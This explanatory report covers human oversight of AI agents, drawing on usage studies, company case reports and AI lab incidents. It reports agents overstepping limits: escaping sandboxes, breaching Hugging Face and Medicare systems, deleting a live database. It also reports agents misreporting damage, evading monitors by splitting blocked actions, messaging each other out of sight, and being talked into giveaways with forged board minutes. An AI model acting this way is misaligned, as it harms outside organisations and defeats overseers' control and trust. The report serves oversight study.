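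Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay everyone whose parcel is more than five days late. A reviewer who knows that the policy threshold is seven days can prevent hundreds of wrong refunds with one decision, so approving plans is a good use of limited attention. But the retailer would still need to check individual payments, because the plan doesn't show whether a particular customer's parcel arrived on time.

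Anthropic is arguing for its own product here. In auto mode, a second AI system decides whether each action may go ahead. Since 14 August, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in this mode unless the customer had chosen another. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Beginners on these plans now start, by default, without the step-by-step approvals that earlier users gave up gradually. If those approvals taught people how the agent behaves, new users will have to learn it some other way.

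Many users had already removed approval requests on their own. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. Employees' settings may therefore let an agent act without the human approval that their company's policy requires.

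Approving drafts without reading them has the same effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. If the retailer's reviewers approve every draft at a glance, the agent in practice works at the least supervised of IMDA's four levels, whatever level the retailer has recorded.

### Knowing the work and knowing the agent

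The number of sessions is a crude measure of experience, because someone can use an agent every day without understanding the work it does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines that understanding directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It mostly compares different people rather than following individuals as they learn, because the data average fewer than two sessions per person.

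Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. It looked at how precise the instructions were, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce.

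Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The more expertise they showed, the more work the agent did after each instruction:

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Troubled sessions that still ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

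Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. Across all sessions, novices achieved it 15% of the time, while people at intermediate level or above achieved it 28% to 33% of the time. A working knowledge of the subject therefore seems to bring most of the benefit. A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations achieved verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

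These results suggest that the retailer should choose supervisors who know its returns policy, even if they have rarely used an agent. In the coding experiment, too, skill in Python was associated with catching more defects, but experience with agents was not.

Anthropic's measures of expertise and success overlap. If a session goes badly and Claude keeps having to correct the user's assumptions, the user looks like a novice, so part of the link between expertise and success may come from how they were measured. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, values and dates, which helps control for other differences between users but not for this overlap. It also could not see whether anyone later used the code. An expert who directs an agent well may still overlook its mistakes, particularly when each prompt produces 3,200 words to read.

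### What developers say they check

Interviews can reveal what people look at and why, which usage records mostly omit. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, which sells coding agents, and 12 used agents daily. The researchers chose experienced people at well-resourced companies, so other users may find supervising agents harder.

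The developers supervised agents at four stages. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then planned the work with it, often dividing a large task into small pieces they could test separately. While it worked, they could watch and intervene, and afterwards they reviewed the result. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" to stay involved in the planning, because an agent left alone would make a technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

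The developers interviewed rarely watched the agent while it worked. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users monitor actively. But the developers were giving agents small tasks, which may not have needed watching, and agents have since taken on longer ones. The developers also noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, so a user can interrupt an agent without having followed what it was doing.

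Most of their effort went into reviewing finished work, where they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries, expecting problems to stand out.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language that they had not known a month earlier.

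The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary because users have more to read than they can manage. That seems fair, but each shortcut has a predictable weakness. An agent can depart from a plan that the user examined carefully. Automatic checks can miss defects, as they did with all the silent defects in the coding experiment. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most dangerous shortcut for a company that is widening an agent's authority, because people then check least in the areas where they are least able to recognise an error. Some developers gave the same task to two agents and felt safer if the results agreed, although both agents can make the same mistake.

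As in the coding experiment, developers checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Another read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Checking harmless work less closely is a sensible use of time, but it gives people less practice at the careful review they will need later.

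With 17 interviews, the researchers could identify these habits but not measure how common they are or how often they fail. People may also describe their own checking inaccurately. In a comment relevant to any company that appoints an owner, one developer said they could not choose the model and had not set up the agents they used, but thought another team probably had.

### When output doubles

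The users in these studies mostly decided for themselves how much to trust an agent, but in an organisation, one person's decision creates work for others. A programmer who lets an agent write twice as much code sends twice as many pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The company shared records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

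By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The number of developers had also grown, so total pull requests had risen 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers had risen only 1.5-fold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
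| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The first row is relative to the starting level. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and roughly 211 of the 310, so the percentage reviewed fell even though they more than doubled their reviewing. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading of good code, so He and colleagues could not tell how many of these reviews were careless. Code that the company labelled as AI-written was no less likely to get a human review than other code of similar size by the same author in the same month. The shortage of attention seems to have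 affected all code, including code that people wrote themselves.

Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the earlier reviews had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers caught enough defects. But people reverse a change only after they notice something wrong with it, and some weaknesses take years to appear. He et al. see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out a slow one.

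These findings come from one company with generous AI budgets and a public target, and the researchers report the changes in review as trends without proving what caused them. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) support the suggested mechanism, indicating that a growing volume of pull requests may lead developers to adopt AI reviewers. The evidence is less dramatic in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People continued to review about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

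This evidence comes mainly from programming, which made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, while customer service and finance made up a few percent each. Programmers can run tests and restore an earlier version of their code, but the retailer has no test that proves a refund was deserved and often can't recover the money. A fall in human review could therefore cost the retailer more.

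He and colleagues recommend that a company set targets for how much people review, and how thoroughly, alongside its output targets. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Late in the study, the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. An owner can record, test and withdraw a rule like that. A gradual loss of attention is much harder to correct, because the records show the same approval whether or not the reviewer read the changes.

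## Case reports from companies that deploy agents

Case reports often show why a company gave an agent more authority or took some away, which usage data rarely reveals. A detailed report can show that a procedure is workable, or how one mistake led to another. Case reports can't show how often agents fail, because ten reports of deleted databases could come from a hundred companies that took the same risk or from a hundred thousand. They also can't show what would have happened if a company had acted differently. Most success stories come from the companies themselves, while failures tend to become public when a customer posts about them or an employee talks to a reporter.

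### GovTech's coding assistants

In October 2025, GovTech gave its developers two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, and added Claude Code in April 2026. According to IMDA, whose framework includes the case, GovTech first tested for common failures and attacks. It then kept the agents away from critical infrastructure and limited them to systems with less access to data. The agents could plan and carry out tasks in a developer's own workspace, but they could not use MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools).

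During this first phase, GovTech built the controls it would need for the second. It set up central logging, ran attack tests on the safeguards, and tried out a scheme that let developers connect agents to approved outside tools from a sandbox, an environment where errors cannot reach other systems. The drug company MSD is likewise building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and will not enable its more autonomous agents until that software is in place.

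GovTech's second phase was just beginning when IMDA described it in mid-2026. The agents would go to developers in other government agencies and then to outside contractors. GovTech's own developers would be the first to connect the agents to approved tools, starting with the design program Figma, so the least experienced users would not get these connections straight away.

The first phase also led GovTech to reduce the burden on the people who approve the agents' actions. Developers can now choose to use a sandbox built into their operating system, where an agent may run some commands without asking for approval. GovTech could justify this without showing that the agents had become more reliable, because the sandbox limits the damage from an error.

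The other lessons GovTech reported were about faulty network settings and a setup so complicated that it discouraged developers. The case study does not report how many errors the agents made or how many the developers caught, so it can't show that the developers became better supervisors.

That gap will matter more as people with less technical training start using agents. GovTech's chief technology officer, Chang Sau Sheong, said of officials who build their own software that "they might not know what they're dabbling with", according to GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too*. The government plans to offer agents to around 150,000 public officers. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reports that GovTech is developing a registry of each agent's owner and purpose, and is first piloting the software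 that includes this registry with some officers. An official could use the registry to find out whom to call about a faulty agent, but would still have to notice the fault.

### CodeBuddy's default checkpoints

Tencent's engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that can write, test and release code. The engineer working with the agent supervises it, and by default has to approve the riskier kinds of action:

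| What the agent is about to do | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read a file or list a folder | No approval |
| Change a file | Approval, which lasts for the session |
| Run a command on the computer | Approval, which is then permanent for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the web | Approval |
| Use an outside tool through MCP | Rules to allow, ask or refuse, plus a trust check when a new tool server connects |

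The rules treat reading as safe, which is reasonable for most code but less so for a file of passwords. Permission to run a command also lasts longer than permission to change a file, which is odd because a command can delete a whole folder. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands and asking for approval again, even if the engineer has already approved a similar command. In its example, an engineer has allowed the agent to download documentation, and a later command downloads the same page but also writes an unexpected file.

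Users and organisations can relax the defaults for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems. This reduces needless requests, but it relies on people to recognise which projects are dangerous. Many Claude Code users, given a similar choice, wrote rules broad enough to allow almost anything.

CodeBuddy attaches plain-language explanations to complex commands, and IMDA gives an example for a dense line of code that backs up a database. The explanation names the folder where the backup will go and describes the command as "a read-only operation". The command does only read the original database, but it also writes a second copy of the data to disk, which could be a problem if the data are confidential. An engineer who relied on the description might overlook the second copy.

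The explanations probably help people who can't read the command at all. But in the browser experiment, presenting the agent's work more clearly did not make people better at catching errors. IMDA's case study has no figures on whether Tencent's engineers refuse more harmful commands when they see an explanation.

### Agents in finance

Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents on work where mistakes can do serious harm. Before the bank can rely on a customer's account of how they became rich, its staff have to compare it with documents such as tax submissions and company reports, and write a memo. The agents extract the information, draft the memo and check it. They start only when a set workflow calls them, and they cannot accept a customer. Staff review the agents' assessment of the documents and later approve the final memo.

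The bank started differently from the way Domanic proposes. It limited the agents' authority but left the stakes high, so its staff practise on cases that matter and have good reason to read carefully. The arrangement is safe only if they do, because when an agent leaves out a suspicious payment, the memo will still look complete to a reviewer who reads only the draft. The case study describes the bank's aims and controls but not how often reviewers correct the drafts.

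Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires, and a large financial institution based in Hong Kong now uses it. Early in development, the company reports, the team noticed that the agent gave wrong answers when it drew on expired policies or on old questionnaires that had relied on them. The team recorded each document's version and expiry date and built a system that supplies only current documents, rather than telling the agent to ignore expired ones. The fault was partly in how the documents were organised, so the fix should remain useful even with a new model.

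The company says the agent cut the time to complete a questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. These questionnaires usually contain hundreds of questions. If one has 300 and a person needs a minute to check each answer, the checking takes five hours. The 15 minutes therefore can't include a full human review, and a buyer should ask how much review the institution still does.

### Project Vend, a shop built to go wrong

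In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers over Slack, while Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. This was a good low-risk deployment because errors did little harm and many people were looking for them.

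Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. It also gave discounts to customers who pressed for them. When an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

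Telling the agent about the mistake did not fix it, so Anthropic had to build the lessons into its tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the agent could always see what it had paid for an item, keep records of orders and collect payment before it bought anything. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It still could not make payments itself, so that it would have to check with a person before each purchase.

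After the changes, the shop rarely had a loss-making week, and Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most effective changes. But Anthropic had also switched to newer models and rewritten the agent's instructions, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. Any of these could have improved the shop's results, so it is hard to be sure how much the research helped.

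Anthropic created a second agent to act as chief executive and keep the first from giving too much away, but it did little good. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A manager who tracked only discounts would have thought the change a success. The supervising agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic attributes its weakness partly to both agents running on the same model and so having many of the same blind spots.

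People still had to correct some of the agents' decisions. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. The shop agent also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and a colleague had to tell it that it had no authority to hire. Nobody lost anything, but the agents might have agreed to the onion contract if the employee who knew about the law had not been reading the chat that day.

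After several months, Anthropic noticed that its employees were testing the agent less and had come to see an AI-run shop in the office as normal. This resembles the loss of vigilance that theory predicts, although the employees may simply have got bored. Anthropic responded by recruiting new testers at the *Wall Street Journal*.

Joanna Stern, one of the newspaper's journalists, described the three-week trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The newsroom began with the older version of the agent, which followed its rules while only a handful of people used it. Then nearly 70 journalists gained access. One got it to give away its stock after more than 140 messages. Another cited a made-up company rule, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. Its losses passed $1,000.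 If a person had to approve each purchase in the newsroom, as in Anthropic's office, that check failed too.

The newer version, which had an agent acting as chief executive, resisted for a while. Then a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

The journalists were trying to break the shop, and Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use. A newer model might also recognise the forgery. Even so, the trial illustrates why good results with one group of customers may not carry over to another. Anthropic's employees had tested the agent for months, but the journalists tried different tricks and were more patient. The retailer could run into the same problem with a $1,000 limit.

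Andon Labs has since given agents much more authority. By April 2026 an agent called Luna was running Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, where it handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has also opened agent-run cafés. When one needed a barista, the agent interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. Andon Labs has built in protections for the workers, presumably because mistakes about people's jobs are harder to repair than mistakes about stock. Luna's best-known error so far is ordering too many candles, as reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

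### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had been building an app with the agent for nine days, describing what he wanted in plain language, with no developer to check the agent's commands. Fortune (2025) reports that a freeze on changes was in force and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, but evidently nothing in the software enforced either.

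Lemkin also had less protection than he thought. Trying out an app is low-risk only if the trial can't reach anything valuable. Replit used the same database for preview, testing and live use, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains, so an experiment could destroy real data. SaaStr calls this the biggest cause of the incident and admits that it had not expected the databases to be shared.

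The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded, although he had lost about 100 hours of work on what heise describes as a demonstration app. In other messages, the agent said it had deleted the data in a panic and destroyed months of work, but the project was only nine days old. Since its description of the damage was unreliable, there is little reason to accept panic as the explanation.

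Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reports. The company began separating test databases from live ones, improved the tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit now says that the agent cannot modify the live database. But when a user publishes an app, any structural changes the agent made to the test database, including deleted tables, also apply to the live one. A user who publishes without checking them could still lose data.

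Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known then how often AI makes false statements, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent when it said the data were gone. The experience taught him to recover faster, but to prevent the deletion, someone would have had to remove the agent's access to live data.

### The disputed outages at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, has far more experience with live systems than Lemkin had, but in December 2025 one of its systems went down for 13 hours after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report based on four unnamed people. The outage mainly affected China. The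 Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the newspaper reported at least two outages, and that a second Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer, was involved.

Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon also called AI's involvement a coincidence, since an ordinary tool or a manual change could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made this mistake, but points out that an agent made it in this case.

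The two explanations are compatible, since someone gave the agent too much authority and the agent used it badly. They differ on whether an engineer with the same access would have deleted the environment, and one outage isn't enough evidence to decide that. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore have to choose between what anonymous sources say and what the company that sells the tool says.

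The reports are more useful on how the agent got its access. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. This is the same weakness as letting the refund agent log in as Anna. AWS may have believed that two people would see any dangerous change, but an agent working for an employee with broad enough permissions could make one without their approval.

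The Decoder reports that AWS made peer review mandatory for these tools only after the incidents. The change is sensible whichever side is right about the cause, because a second engineer might notice either the excessive permissions or the plan to delete the environment.

A company can look for this kind of gap before an agent finds it. The retailer could create a test order, have its agent try to refund $60 without approval, and check whether the payment system blocks it. It should repeat the test whenever someone changes the agent's account, because the change may have removed the limit.

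## Case reports from AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models and use them internally before customers can. In 2026, both companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and described how they responded. These incidents suggest that experience alone does not make an organisation good at supervising agents. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, partly in answer to politicians, and is more reliable about when events happened than why.

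### Pausing a model and restoring access

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI began limited internal use of a research model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the model behaved in ways earlier tests had not revealed. During one exercise, staff told the agent to post its results only to Slack. The public project it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the agent spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results there. Earlier models had given up at that point.

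OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record attempts credited it.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it. It turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the agent had done. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because an agent had evaded a check by splitting a blocked action into harmless-looking parts. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work may continue.

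OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion since.

Limited access exposed a fault and the company repaired it before widening access, which is close to what advocates of starting small hope for. But the replay used the kind of failure that had inspired the safeguards, so it is better evidence that they would catch a repeat than that they would catch a new kind of failure. Leaving the decision to the user is also a weakness, because the user wants the work finished.

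### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff discovered that other agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and some went looking for the answers. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but since May, agents in training and testing had been using an internal software service to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

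OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI released with it on 26 August give the main decisions:

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July response |
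| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced the activity to a test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the software service | They took it offline, blocked the known routes and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
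| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Staff found credentials linking the activity to Hugging Face | They informed Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

Staff therefore had evidence of trouble three times before the breach of 11 to 13 July. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the next alert did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered. They treated the problem as a security fault, closed the holes they knew about and allowed the tests to restart within two days. The agents found a new route to the internet the day after the restart.

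Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI, a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data were safe. Three days later, OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably the attackers.

Stopping the model was also difficult. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving its family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still receiving a little traffic. The six cyber agencies recommend a central register of agents to prevent this kind of lapse.

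Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but excludes the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the response on 5 July. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main source on the decisions that matter most to a company learning to supervise agents.

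METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and whether a developer's planned fixes address those causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### A new rule for stopping agents

OpenAI has since specified more clearly when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

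OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, but it was not running them on these tests. It now requires them for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, which the responders on 27 June did not do.

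A real incident tested the new arrangements on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That was far quicker than in the summer, but if the alert was rated among the most severe and reached the responders at once, they exceeded the 30-minute limit by about two hours. If it was rated lower, OpenAI had not treated an agent's escape to the internet as one of its most serious events.

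OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before restarting, the company sent teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. This was a stricter condition for restarting than in July, because the company looked for flaws it did not yet know about.

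It still depended on OpenAI's own judgement. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier that year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

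### Telling the Australian government

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent doing ordinary research gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the agent was looking into public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria and took unauthorised steps when it had trouble finding the figures. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw medical records.

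OpenAI learned of the access in August, while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face breach. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The email came 12 weeks after the access, and at least ten days, possibly almost six weeks, after OpenAI learned of it.

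Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had regarded the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical contacts.

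Both are natural mistakes for an investigator inside the company. But the organisation whose system an agent has entered needs to know quickly, even before anyone can explain what happened, so that it can change its passwords and check for damage. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. An escalation path that ends with the company's own executives is therefore incomplete. If the retailer's refund agent got into a courier's system, someone would have to call the courier before finishing the investigation.

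OpenAI now says it will notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information. When it found a later breach involving New South Wales, it alerted the state government within 48 hours. This is only one case, and it came soon after Australia's prime minister publicly criticised the company, but it is better evidence of a change than the promise alone.

OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 to look for past incidents. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations.

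### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests ran in another company's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on that one setting being correct.

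In a letter to Anthropic, the American congressman Casar (2026) writes that the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months. He argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests that its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic started its review only two days after OpenAI's announcement, which supports his concern. He also complains that the company did not fully explain when staff must report an incident to its leaders, affected organisations or the government. As a result, less is publicly known about who knew what at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

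Anthropic was already spending heavily on security when the first incident happened. In early April, it began a company-wide effort, moving about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. But the effort overlooked tests, particularly those run by outside companies. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Teams could meet their criteria without closing this gap.

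After discovering the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. Before restarting its own tests, it took three steps:

- It built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.
- It searched the records of recent tests for other escapes and faulty settings.
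- It moved high-risk tests to better-isolated systems.

Anthropic has also asked outside testers to check the isolation before every test, test under close supervision whether the model can escape, and confirm that the task can be solved. It asked them to state limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", rather than telling the model that it has no access. In the July cases, the models had been told they had no access, which was false and may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real.

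Most of the paused training has resumed, but some must wait for a person to review it. Such reviews had already fallen behind in the spring, when Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than it could vet them. The software company where pull requests outgrew reviewers had the same problem. In April Anthropic froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings.

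### Why a test or internal use was not low-risk

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach if a barrier fails. In these incidents, that included other organisations' live systems, even though the work might have seemed low-risk because no customer depended on it and it mostly took place in environments that staff believed were isolated. Some effects were also hard to reverse, such as when agents copied some private data to a public page during the Hugging Face incident. The agent in Project Vend, by contrast, could give away stock but could not make payments itself.

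The cybersecurity tests also made harmful actions more likely than they would have been in ordinary use of the product. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards in customers' versions so that it could measure their full abilities. It later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold.

Some tasks may have had no legitimate solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A persistent agent that cannot solve a task properly has more reason to try something else. Testers also run such tests many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear.

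Testing hacking skills is not the only danger, since the Medicare agent was doing ordinary research but could reach live government websites.

Safeguards can also be weaker for people who work for the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month gap when filters against help with biological weapons were not running on contractors' conversations. The model itself is no safer when contractors use it, though it may be reasonable to trust them more than the public.

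A retailer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it tests a new refund agent on invented orders but leaves the agent connected to its real email system. The agent could then promise money to a real customer. Before the test, the retailer should list everything the agent could reach if the sandbox failed, then disconnect whatever the test does not need. If the agent needs a live connection, the retailer should supervise the test as closely as live work.

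### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety standards. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its permissions, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company had to balance persistence with staying within limits.

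OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns a day before its annual developer conference, although the model had improved in other respects. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision shows that a company can keep to a safety standard even when that means cancelling a product launch.

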